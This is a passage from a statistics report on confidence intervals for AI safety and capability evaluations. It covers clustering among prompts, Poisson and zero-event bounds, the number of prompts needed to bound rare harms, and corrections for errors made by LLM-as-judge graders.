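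The cluster bootstrap did worse than no correction in the extreme case. Its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. With two, the interval runs from one repository's success rate to the other's, so it contains the true rate only when the two fall on opposite sides of it, which happens about half the time.

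More generally, a cluster bootstrap can't reach beyond the highest and lowest cluster rates. If each cluster is equally likely to fall above or below the true rate, coverage with *k* clusters can be at most

$$1-2^{\,1-k},$$

which is 50% for two clusters and 87.5% for four. A jailbreak test with four attack families would run into this limit however many prompts it used per family.

With two clusters, the survey adjustment doesn't understate the uncertainty, but it makes the interval too wide to be useful. Dean and Pagano's factor is 0.024 with one degree of freedom, so 40 tasks count as less than one independent trial. For a measured rate of 50%, the Wilson interval would run from 5% to 95%.

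| Test | ρ | Clusters ignored | Cluster bootstrap | Best correction tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed: 200 inputs, 5 answers each | 0.025 | not tested | 95.2% | 95.2% (cluster bootstrap) |
| Anglin: 20 people, about 30 texts each | 0.11 | about 65% | 91.7% | 94.7% (Agresti–Coull with Dean and Pagano's adjustment) |
| Qiu: 10 templates, 10 problems each | 0.74 | 51% | 85% | 93% (ρ from a pilot) |
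| Qiu: 1 repository, 40 tasks | 0.037 | 83% | 0% | 94% to 95% (ρ from earlier results) |

The number of clusters explains most of the pattern. A cluster bootstrap is adequate with a hundred or more clusters. With about 20, an adjustment for the number of clusters brings coverage close to 95%. With one or two, the test contains almost no information about how clusters differ, so the tester has to get it from another source.

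### Borrowing ρ from earlier results

Qiu corrects for clustering by estimating ρ from other data and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the resulting design effect. On GSM-Symbolic, the other data were a pilot of 160 problems from 40 templates, which came from 15 original questions that didn't appear in the test. For ten templates of ten problems each, the pilot's ρ of 0.74 made the interval 2.8 times as wide. The widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage across the three designs with fewer than 100 templates.

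The SWE-bench pilot needed no new runs because other developers had already published their results. Qiu estimated ρ from ten randomly chosen systems and applied it to the other 119. Coverage was 94% to 95%, even with a single repository. Using three earlier systems worked nearly as well as using ten. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with six original questions gave 90% coverage for the ten-template design. Qiu recommends at least 15 sources.

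A developer could do the same with jailbreak results from earlier versions of a model. Qiu's GSM-Symbolic pilot took 2,560 model calls, while a single evaluation took 1,600, so the pilot is worth running only if several later evaluations use the same ρ. Earlier results can also show when adding more problems per template would help little. At a ρ of 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

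These coverage figures are narrow evidence for borrowing ρ. The GSM-Symbolic experiment estimated ρ on one set of questions and applied it to another set for the same model. The SWE-bench experiment borrowed ρ between systems on the same tasks, and averaged over many systems. Individual systems varied widely, with the middle 90% having a ρ between 0.007 and 0.073. With 20 tasks per repository, that range gives design effects from 1.1 to 2.4, so a borrowed value that suits a typical system can be wrong for the one being tested. Qiu treats ρ as a property of a particular model on a particular benchmark, and advises developers to estimate it again once they have their own results.

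When clusters are large, a small error in ρ causes a large error in the design effect. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines differences between models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subject categories. At about 860 questions per category, a ρ of just 0.01 gives a design effect of 9.6. The paper resamples the categories 1,000 times to get a range for both ρ and the design effect. A safety tester could use the same method to get a range for a borrowed ρ, then use a value near the top of it.

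### Success in at least one of 16 tries

Pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, is the capability-testing counterpart of an attack success rate over several tries. Qiu's correction failed for pass@16 on GSM-Symbolic, where the widened interval covered the true rate 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

One likely reason is that the pilot's estimates of ρ were very unstable. The median for pass@16 was 0.28, but the middle 90% of estimates ran from 0 to 0.61, depending on which questions were in the pilot. Increasing the pilot from 15 to 24 questions raised coverage with ten templates to 82%. Another explanation is that the widening formula may leave out features of the sampling that matter more for pass@16. Qiu couldn't separate the two explanations and recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated. The same caution applies to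 intervals widened this way for attack success within 16 tries.

An earlier version of Qiu's analysis made the correction look better than it was. GSM-Symbolic has easier and harder templates based on the same original questions, and the first split put templates based on the same question in both the pilot and the test. Coverage for pass@16 with ten templates was 80% under that split and 76% under the new one, although the new pilot's smaller number of distinct questions may explain part of the drop. Safety prompts also often include several variants of the same request. If a team rewrites each AdvBench request in several styles, all versions of a request belong together in either the pilot or the test.

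### When the correction works for the wrong reason

A correction for clustering can restore coverage even when the questions share no templates or other sources. Qiu showed this with MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by dividing it into 35 cells by subject and difficulty and building each test from all the problems in 12 of the cells. Intervals that ignored the cells had 58% coverage. Treating the cells as clusters, with a ρ of 0.40 from a pilot, raised coverage to 95%.

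The scores varied because each test had a different mix of subjects and difficulty levels, so that result is weaker evidence of clustering than it looks. When Qiu gave every test the same mix, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The design-effect formula fits whenever the groups' average scores differ, whatever the reason.

The same caution applies to XSTest, where the estimated ρ between prompt types is also 0.40. Correcting for this correlation is right only if the tester wants the refusal rate over new prompt types. Qiu advises fixing the mix of subjects and difficulty first, then estimating ρ for whatever would still change from one test to the next.

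### What carries over to safety tests

None of these experiments measured refusals, jailbreaks or harms. The relation between the design effect and coverage should still apply to rates that aren't too close to 0% or 100%, because it doesn't depend on what the trials measure. It predicted the loss of coverage to within about a percentage point for both Anglin's simulated texts and Qiu's ten templates.

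A value of ρ from one evaluation can't be assumed to hold in another. Qiu's 0.74 comes from one small model on mathematics problems, using the average of 16 answers to each problem. Averaging removes much of the randomness in individual answers, so ρ would be lower with one answer per problem. Jailbreak templates might be more or less alike than mathematics templates, and a template that worked on one model may fail on another.

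*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how strong the dependence can be. It contains 487 public reports of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents. In 336 of them a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm, with a Wilson interval of 20% to 29%. Many records came from the same websites, so Kumar and colleagues also resampled whole websites, which widened the interval to 15% to 38%. This implies a design effect of about 6, so the 336 records carry about as much information as 50 independent ones.

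One website supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without that website and to 40% without the ten largest, which is just outside even the wider interval. Kumar and colleagues warn that neither interval describes a wider population, because the registry contains whatever people chose to disclose. It can't be used to estimate how often deployed agents cause harm. Nobody knows the true share, so the example shows how much an interval can widen but can't be used to test its coverage.

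The largest gap in the evidence is at low rates. Anglin's nested simulation corresponds to a harm rate of 10%. Franco and colleagues simulated rates down to about 5%, but they excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, which includes every sample with no events. Their coverage figures therefore don't apply to a jailbreak test in which every template failed. At a true rate of 5%, 21% of tests with 30 independent trials have no events, and clustering raises that share.

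## Rare harms, Poisson intervals and samples with no events

A test of 500 prompts should yield about five harmful answers if the true harm rate is 1%, and most likely none if it is 0.1%. For harms this rare, the expected number of harmful answers is a better guide to what a test can show than the number of prompts. When the number of prompts *n* is large and the harm rate *p* is small, the binomial distribution depends almost entirely on that expected number, μ = *np*.

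Replacing *p* with μ/*n* in the binomial formula gives

$$P(X=k)=\frac{n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)}{n^k}\cdot\frac{\mu^k}{k!}\left(1-\frac{\mu}{n}\right)^{n-k}.$$

If *n* grows while μ stays the same, the first fraction approaches 1 and the last factor approaches *e*<sup>−μ</sup>. What remains is the Poisson distribution:

$$P(X=k)=e^{-\mu}\frac{\mu^k}{k!}.$$

The binomial and Poisson models are already very close at the size of a typical benchmark. With 520 prompts and a true rate of 0.1%, the probability of no harmful answers is 59.44% under the binomial and 59.45% under the Poisson.

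The Poisson model is more than an approximation when there is no fixed number of trials. A red team may work for 40 hours and log every harmful output it gets, and an hour can contain none or several. Similarly, a company may monitor harmful outputs per million conversations, and one conversation can contain more than one. In both cases the expected count is a rate multiplied by the exposure (the hours or conversations observed). The model assumes that the rate is steady and that one event doesn't make another more likely. Meng, Max and Vaida (2026) start from the same model in *Modeling Risks with Masked Causes and Variable Exposure* to study concussions per hour of children's sport, where each child has a different exposure.

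### The Garwood interval

Garwood's interval applies the Clopper–Pearson method to Poisson counts. The lower limit is the mean at which *x* or more events would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the mean at which *x* or fewer would. Software finds both from the chi-square distribution:

$$\mu_L=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.025,\;2x},\qquad \mu_U=\tfrac12\,\chi^2_{0.975,\;2(x+1)}.$$

The subscripts give the percentile and the degrees of freedom, and the lower limit is zero if there are no events. Dividing by the exposure turns the limits into rates. If a red team gets 3 harmful outputs in 40 hours, the limits for the mean are 0.62 and 8.77. The measured rate is 7.5 per 100 hours, with an interval from 1.5 to 21.9.

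Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, compares this interval with several alternatives and recommends it to physicists, who often count very few events. Its coverage never falls below the nominal level, but is often higher. When the expected count is 1, its coverage is 98%, compared with 63% for the Poisson version of the Wald interval, *x* ± 1.96√*x*. The Wald interval's coverage is so low mainly because the interval has zero width when there are no events.

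Some intervals with guaranteed coverage are shorter than Garwood's, but they can behave oddly. For example, Crow and Gardner's interval at a lower confidence level can extend beyond their interval at a higher one. Porter finds the extra width of Garwood's intervals acceptable because they avoid this problem.

### Poisson intervals for a fixed number of prompts

Testers can also use a Poisson interval when the number of prompts is fixed, and for rare harms it differs little from a binomial interval. For Claude 2's 4 flagged prompts out of 328, the Garwood (Poisson) interval is 0.33% to 3.12% and the Clopper–Pearson (binomial) interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. For 3 harmful answers in 50, Garwood gives 1.2% to 17.5% and Clopper–Pearson gives 1.3% to 16.5%.

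The gap grows with the rate because a Poisson count has no upper limit, while a binomial count can't exceed *n*. The variance of a measured rate is *p*/*n* under the Poisson model and *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* under the binomial model. An interval based on the Poisson standard error is therefore wider by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-p}}.$$

A Poisson interval is 1% wider than a binomial interval when the rate is 2%, 5% wider at 10%, and 41% wider at 50%. For a jailbreak that works 90% of the time, the Poisson interval would be more than three times as wide as it should be.

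A Poisson interval is wider than a binomial one, but the extra width depends only on the rate, so it doesn't account for how alike the prompts are. In the earlier example of 12 harmful answers to 200 prompts from 20 templates, the design effect was 3.7, so the standard error should be 1.9 times the binomial one. The Poisson model makes it only 1.03 times as large. The Garwood interval is 3.1% to 10.5%, whereas the adjusted Wilson interval had an upper limit of 16.6%.

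Clustering also affects counts per hour. A red-teamer who finds a working jailbreak may get ten more harmful outputs from it in the next hour. Events then come in bursts, so the total varies more between red-teaming exercises than a Poisson count would.

### The quasi-Poisson correction

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean. The quasi-Poisson model lets the variance be φ times the mean, and the tester estimates φ from how far the counts in separate clusters stray from their expected values. For a single rate measured in *k* clusters, with *xⱼ* events in cluster *j* and *eⱼ* expected at the overall rate, the estimate is

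$$\hat\varphi=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{(x_j-e_j)^2}{e_j}.$$

The tester then multiplies the Poisson standard error by the square root of this estimate. In the template example, each template is expected to produce 0.6 harmful answers, and φ is 3.6, almost the same as the design effect. The interval is −0.4% to 12.4%, with a lower limit below zero, as often happens with Wald intervals. Computing the interval for the logarithm of the rate and converting back gives 2.1% to 17.5%, much closer to the intervals from the better corrections in the earlier comparison.

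Meng and colleagues tested the correction in a simulation. Each data set had 1,000 people who spent time under two conditions, one with twice the event rate of the other. The counts had 1.5 or 3 times the Poisson variance. The intervals were for the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, so their coverage is only indirect evidence about intervals for a single harm rate.

Uncorrected intervals had 70.5% to 91.6% coverage across settings. With the correction, coverage was 93.4% to 95.9% in most settings, but 90.9% to 93.1% when people averaged one event each and varied little in how long they spent under one of the conditions. The large-sample formula for ignored clusters, with φ in place of the design effect, fits the uncorrected results well. It predicts coverage of 89% at φ = 1.5 and 74% at φ = 3.

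Some analysts correct only when the estimated φ is above 2, which is too high a threshold because uncorrected coverage in the simulation was only 88.5% to 91.6% at φ = 1.5. The correction also changed a conclusion in the concussion data, where φ was about 1.8. Running sports had 0.15 times the concussion rate of other sports. The Poisson interval for this ratio was 0.02 to 0.94, but the quasi-Poisson interval was 0.01 to 1.71, which does not rule out equal risk.

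The correction will probably work less well for a safety tester with 20 templates than these results suggest, because 20 templates give a much worse estimate of φ than 1,000 people do. The coverage figures also leave out data sets in which the estimated rate under one condition was zero, which made up as much as 14% of the total in the worst setting. With no events at all, φ can't be calculated because its formula divides zero by zero.

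### No harmful answers in 100 prompts

Kaur calls a test with no harmful answers a clean sheet. If the trials are independent, its probability is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Under the Poisson model, the upper bound on *p* solves *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> = 0.05, so *np* is 2.996. Rounding up gives the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the modern discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned doctors that seeing no events doesn't mean there is no risk. Drug-safety specialists still use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The rule's bound is always higher than the exact one. With 30 trials it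 is 10% instead of 9.5%, and with ten trials it is 30% instead of 26%.

The next table compares upper limits for no events in 100 independent trials.

| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0% |
| Exact, one-sided | 2.95% |
| Rule of three | 3.00% |
| Clopper–Pearson, two-sided | 3.62% |
| Garwood, two-sided | 3.69% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 3.70% |
| Agresti–Coull, two-sided | 4.44% |

Most of the difference between 2.95% and 3.62% comes from how the methods divide the permitted 5% error. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below the true rate and a 2.5% chance of falling entirely above it. With no events, the lower limit is zero, so the interval can't fall above the true rate. GraphPad's *The meaning of 95% confidence when the numerator is zero* explains that the usual "95%" interval is then really a 97.5% interval. A one-sided upper bound allows the full 5%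 chance of falling below the true rate.

Testers should choose between the one-sided bound and the two-sided interval before they see the results. Suppose a tester reports two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals but switches to the one-sided bound whenever there are no events. With 100 trials and a true rate of 3%, the bound misses the true rate in the 4.8% of tests with no events, and the two-sided interval misses it in the 1.1% of tests with eight or more. Coverage is therefore 94.2%, although each method guarantees at least 95% when used consistently.

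A one-sided Wilson interval is risky here. It uses 1.645 in place of 1.96 and gives an upper limit of 2.63% for no events in 100 trials. A model with a harm rate just above that limit would still produce no events in 100 trials 6.9% of the time.

Porter objects to publishing only an upper limit because other researchers can't easily combine it with their own results. They need the number of events and trials from each test to pool the results. For example, no events in 100 trials and one event in 300 can be pooled as one in 400 if both tests measured the same rate.

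### A clean sheet from related prompts

Clustering prompts by template makes samples with no harmful answers more common. If template *j* has harm rate *pⱼ*, the chance that *m* prompts from it all draw harmless answers is (1 − *pⱼ*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Averaged over templates, this chance is higher than (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>, where *p* is the average rate, unless every template has the same rate. A few dangerous templates can account for most of the harm, and a test with few templates can easily miss them.

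Suppose a model's true harm rate is 5% and a tester runs ten prompts from each of ten templates. With independent prompts, the chance of a clean sheet is 0.6%. With ρ = 0.2, the beta-binomial model gives

$$\left[\prod_{i=0}^{9}\frac{3.8+i}{4+i}\right]^{10}=0.065,$$

or 6.5%. The one-sided bound of 2.95% is supposed to be too low at most 5% of the time, and clean sheets alone exceed that. A test with one harmful answer has an upper bound of 4.66%, which is also below 5%, and this result has a probability of 10%. The bound therefore misses in about 17% of tests. At a true rate of 3%, it misses in 20% of them.

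A tester who saw no events can't correct for this from the test's own data, because they contain no information about ρ. The US National Center for Health Statistics faces the same problem when, for example, no one in a survey group has a certain disease. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, tell its analysts to use the actual sample size when there are no events, since the effective one is undefined. A reviewer then decides whether to publish the estimate. Using the actual sample size to calculate the interval amounts to assuming that ρ is zero, so a safety tester who copied the calculation without the review would report too low an upper bound.

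It is better to show how the bound changes with ρ, as the table does for 20 templates with ten prompts each and no harmful answers. The beta-binomial column gives the harm rate at which the probability of seeing no harmful answers would be 5%. The last column uses the effective sample size in the exact formula.

| ρ | Beta-binomial bound | Exact formula on effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent prompts) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
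| 0.1 | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| 1 (identical outcomes within a template) | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The two columns differ because the design effect describes the variance of the measured rate, while the bound depends on the probability of getting no events, which depends on the whole distribution of risk across templates. Suppose that 14% of templates work a third of the time and the rest never do. This also gives a ρ of 0.3, but the average harm rate is 4.7%, and the probability of getting no events is still 5%. A tester who assumed a beta distribution with the same ρ would report a bound of 3.4%.

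So even a good estimate of ρ from earlier models leaves some doubt about the bound. The effective-sample-size figure is higher than either of these, so it is the safer choice in this example, despite Kaur's objection to putting fractional sample sizes into an exact formula. Only the 13.9% bound holds for any distribution of risk, provided the tester drew the templates independently from the population of interest. The tester needs more templates to lower this bound. With 60, it would be 4.9%, even with one prompt from each.

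### What a clean sheet on AdvBench can show

For a model that gives no harmful answers to AdvBench's 520 prompts, Kaur calculates a one-sided upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers, or about one in 174. This treats the prompts as independent. If they formed 52 groups of ten with a within-group correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the beta-binomial bound would be 0.82%.

A harm rate below 0.57% could still be too high for some harms, and AdvBench has little power to detect such rates. Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of producing no harmful responses on AdvBench. The chance is 73.1% for StrongREJECT's 313 prompts and still 12.2% for the largest set Kaur examined, which has 2,100 questions.

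The same result can be strong evidence about a more common harm. Kaur compares how probable a sample with no events is under two possible harm rates, one twice the other. On AdvBench, such a sample is about 14 times as likely at a true rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. If the prior odds were even, it would strongly favour the lower rate in the first comparison and only slightly favour it in the second.

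### How many prompts a rare harm requires

A tester who observes no events needs about 3/*p* independent trials to get a 95% upper bound below a rate *p*. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) finds that showing a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for a tool that flags AI-written text takes 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms. Kaur gets the same figure for harm rates, since the sample must be large enough that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have less than a 5% chance of producing no events.

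Estimating a rare rate takes many more trials than bounding it. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* looks for sample sizes at which an interval's coverage stays within one percentage point of 95% and its average margin of error is at most half the true rate. Wilson intervals met both criteria with the fewest trials.

| True rate | Chance of a clean sheet on 520 prompts | Trials for an upper bound below this rate, with no events | Trials to estimate the rate to within half its value (Wilson) |
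|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 2,600 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 | 26,000 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 | 290,000 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 2,900,000 |

The last column corresponds to 26 to 29 expected events in every row. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) finds a similar number with a different method. Its simulations used a true rate of one in a million and continued sampling until a set number of events had occurred. With about 30 events, even the Wald interval was reliable, and the Wilson and exact intervals performed similarly.

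At low rates, an interval with good coverage can still be too wide. With 100 trials and a true rate of 1%, the Wilson interval's coverage is a tolerable 92.1%, but its average margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. That is narrow enough to show that the harm rate is below 10%, but too wide to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%.

The sample sizes that assume no harmful answers are minimums, because a model whose true rate is below the limit can still produce one and fail the test. Suppose a developer needs an upper bound below 0.1% and runs 2,995 prompts. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would have a 22% chance of producing no harmful answers. At 0.01%, the chance would be 74%. A plan that allows one harmful answer needs about 4,740 prompts to reach the same bound. The developer has to choose the plan in advance, because adding prompts after a failure changes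 the error rate.

Comparing two models takes many more prompts than showing that one model's harm rate is low. If one model gives no harmful responses to 299 prompts, the upper confidence limit for its harm rate is below 1%. By Kaur's calculation, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, even with a one-sided test.

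Some harms are much rarer. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example of how rarely a well-aligned model might produce an unsafe output. A tester would need about three million independent trials without an event to put the rate below that. At that rate, a service that gives 100 million answers a day would still produce about 100 unsafe ones.

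*SCARCE* (2026) aims to estimate such rates with fewer trials by adapting subset simulation, an engineering method that breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps. If each of six steps has a 10% probability given the one before, the failure has a probability of one in a million, and a tester can estimate each step from a manageable sample. Engineers usually have a physical measure of how close a structure is to failing, but language models have no obvious equivalent, so *SCARCE* learns a score from numerical representations of the data, based on how near each case lies to known failures. A kind of failure unlike the known ones could receive a low score and drop out at an early step, making the estimated rate too low.

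## Allowing for errors made by the grader

When harmful answers are rare, even a careful grader can flag more harmless answers than harmful ones. A confidence interval computed from the grader's labels then covers the rate at which the grader flags answers, which may be far from the rate at which the model gives harmful answers.

A grader's sensitivity, *S*, is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *F*, is the share of harmless answers that it flags. If the true harm rate is *p*, the flagged rate is

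$$q=pS+(1-p)F.$$

Suppose the true harm rate is 2%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3%. The flagged rate is then 4.74%, with 1.8 points from harmful answers and 2.94 from harmless ones. In a test of 500 prompts, the grader would flag about 24 answers, and about 15 of those would be harmless. The Wilson interval for 24 in 500 is 3.2% to 7.0%, which excludes the true rate.

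Adding prompts makes this worse, because the interval tightens around 4.74%. The table gives exact coverage for Wilson intervals with this grader.

| Prompts | Coverage of the flagged rate (4.74%) | Coverage of the true harm rate (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97% | 58% |
| 100 | 94% | 48% |
| 200 | 96% | 26% |
| 500 | 96% | 6% |

With 1,000 prompts, coverage of the true rate is about 0.1%.

The same grader would underestimate any harm rate above 23%, because the harmful answers it misses would outnumber the harmless ones it wrongly flags. At 23%, the two kinds of error cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a worse grader, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%, on tests of 1,000 responses. Uncorrected intervals had almost no coverage except at a few true rates. For that grader, the errors cancel at a true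 rate of 75%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation above for the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-F}{S-F}.$$

In the example, this gives (4.74 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. If the error rates are known, the tester can apply the same formula to both Wilson limits. For 24 flagged answers in 500, the corrected interval is 0.3% to 4.6%, and it covers the true rate exactly as often as the original interval covers the flagged rate.

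Testers rarely know the error rates, so they estimate them from a calibration set of answers that both people and the grader have labelled. If the set contains *m*₁ harmful and *m*₀ harmless answers, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(S-F)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{m_0}+p^2\,\frac{S(1-S)}{m_1}\right].$$

The terms in the brackets come from the test itself, the estimate of *F* and the estimate of *S*. Lee and colleagues build an interval from this formula after adding imaginary observations to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do for a single rate. In their simulation, the interval's coverage was close to 95% at every true rate.

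| How the tester treats the grader's errors | Interval for 24 flagged answers in 500 |
|---|---|
| Ignores them | 3.2% to 7.0% |
| Knows both error rates exactly | 0.3% to 4.6% |
| Estimates them from 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers | 0% to 4.9% |
| Estimates them from 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers | 0% to 6.1% |

With 100 calibration answers of each kind, uncertainty about the false-positive rate accounts for three quarters of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity accounts for roughly 0.1%. This is because nearly every answer in the test is harmless, so an error in the false-positive rate affects nearly all of them. People checking a grader for rare harms should therefore spend most of their time labelling harmless answers. An approximate rule from Lee and colleagues gives about 11 harmless answers to each harmful one in this example.

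A small calibration set can make the corrected result nearly useless. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), automatic scoring gave a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions of an interactive evaluation. The Rogan–Gladen correction reduced it to 3.2 points, but with only 48 calibration answers per condition, the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. The calculation draws each error rate from a posterior with a Jeffreys prior, so a grader with no misses in a small calibration set isn't treated as perfect.

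The correction also works with clustered data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as the grader to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers are similar. Each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds resamples whole papers, draws a new sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) from binomial distributions based on the calibration results, and applies the correction. A jailbreak tester could do the same, resampling templates instead of papers.

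If the grader flags nothing, the formula gives zero or a negative rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in a customer-facing agent, and concludes that a flagged rate of 0% can't bound the true rate without human labels. If a grader flags none of 500 independent trials, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.6%. The harm rate could then be up to 0.7% if the grader's sensitivity is known to be 90%, or up to 3% if it is known to be 20%. If the grader never recognises this kind of harm, the result gives no upper bound on the harm rate.

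### Reusing error rates from another model

Human labels are expensive, so a tester may want to measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to every new model. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the share of harmful answers changes between models, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if *S* and *F* stay the same. Suppose a new model also has a true harm rate of 2%, but its refusals discuss the harmful request at length, so the grader's false-positive rate rises from 3% to 5%. The flagged rate becomes 6.7%, and a correction that still uses 3% gives a harm rate of 4.3%.

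The size of this error depends on *S* − *F*, known as Youden's *J*. Halving *J* doubles the effect of a mistaken error rate on the estimate and quadruples the variance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *J* for graders of multiple-choice benchmark answers in mathematics and biology. On biology, the grader Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for different models in that subject could produce a confident estimate of their difference with the wrong sign. In simulations where *J* differed enough between models, intervals corrected with shared error rates had lower coverage than uncorrected intervals.

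Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model before sharing anything. This uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save, but a tester who finds stable error rates can reuse them in later evaluations of the same models.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the assumption of stable error rates by checking the grader on a random sample of the very answers being tested. For a harm rate, it works as follows:

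1. The grader labels all the answers, for example 500, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
2. The tester picks 100 of them at random, and people label those by hand.
3. For each of the 100, the tester subtracts the grader's label from the human one. The result is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a missed harm and 0 for agreement.
4. The tester adds the average difference to the flagged rate among the other 400.

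Suppose the grader flags 19 of the 400, or 4.75%. Among the 100 hand-labelled answers, people find two harmful ones, both of which the grader flagged, and three false alarms. The average difference is −3 points, so the estimate is 1.75%. With *N* answers labelled only by the grader and *n* labelled by hand, the variance is

$$\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{N}+\frac{s_d^2}{n},$$

where *s<sub>d</sub>*² is the sample variance of the differences. The standard error is 2.0 percentage points.

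The hand labels alone give an estimate of 2% with a standard error of only 1.4 points, so using the grader has made the estimate less precise. The grader mislabels about 3.1% of answers, more than the 2% that are harmful, so the differences between its labels and the human labels vary more than the human labels do.

A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the grader a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

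$$\hat p=\bar h+\lambda\,(\hat q_{\text{rest}}-\hat q_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here *h̄* is the harm rate in the human labels, and the term in brackets is the difference between the flagged rate in the other answers and the flagged rate in the hand-labelled ones. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. The best weight in the example is about 0.3, which lowers the standard error to 1.2 points.

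Arawjo expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2(1-n/N_{\mathrm{all}})},$$

where *r* is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones, and *N*<sub>all</sub> is the total number of answers. Arawjo advises aiming for an *r*² of at least 0.4 and not bothering with a grader below 0.2. The grader in the example agrees with people on 97% of answers but has an *r*² of only 0.33, because so few answers are harmful. The 100 hand labels are worth about 136, and grading any number of extra answers by machine could never raise that above 149.

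People need to label a random sample of answers, including some that the grader passed. Safety teams often have people check only the answers that a grader flags, which removes false alarms but can't reveal missed harms. If the grader's sensitivity is 20%, that procedure would turn a true harm rate of 2% into a measured rate of 0.4%. The team also shouldn't use the same labels to improve the grader's prompt, because the grader would then make fewer errors on those answers than on others.

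### Testing the correction on biased graders

Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies PPI to the Wilson interval and to nine standard significance tests. Most of the evidence for the package concerns comparisons between groups of answers that don't truly differ. A false positive in such a comparison corresponds to a 95% interval for the difference that excludes zero, the true value, so the false positive rate should be 5%.

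The simulated graders had biases of 0.03, 0.07 or 0.30 standard deviations of the true scores, and some favoured one group over another. Arawjo also varied the graders' random noise, from almost none to so much that a grader was barely better than chance. Other graders gave long answers higher scores, avoided the ends of the rating scale, or were usually accurate but occasionally very wrong. The main simulations crossed several of these factors in 2,046 scenarios per test, with 200 data sets in each.

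For real data, Arawjo used translations, app reviews, privacy judgments and chatbot comparisons that both people and language models had scored. The groups compared were the same items scored by different graders, so any difference between them came from the graders. The test is deliberately harsh, which helps explain the high uncorrected rates.

| Data | False positives without correction | False positives with PPI |
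|---|---|---|
| Simulated ratings, continuous or on a 1–5 scale | 15% to 17% | 4.4% to 5.3% |
| Real graders | 57% to 97% | 4.3% to 5.9% |

The ranges are averages for the nine tests. In the worst individual scenarios, the corrected rate reached 12.5%, though some of that excess is probably chance. When the simulation used a non-random sample of answers for human labelling, one test's corrected rate reached 59% in its worst scenario.

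Researchers often defend a grader by reporting Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For yes-or-no labels, Arawjo found that higher kappa reduced false positives, but the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. Kappa combines all disagreements into one number, so it can be high even if most of the remaining errors favour the same model. For ratings on a scale, the risk of false positives was greatest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect".

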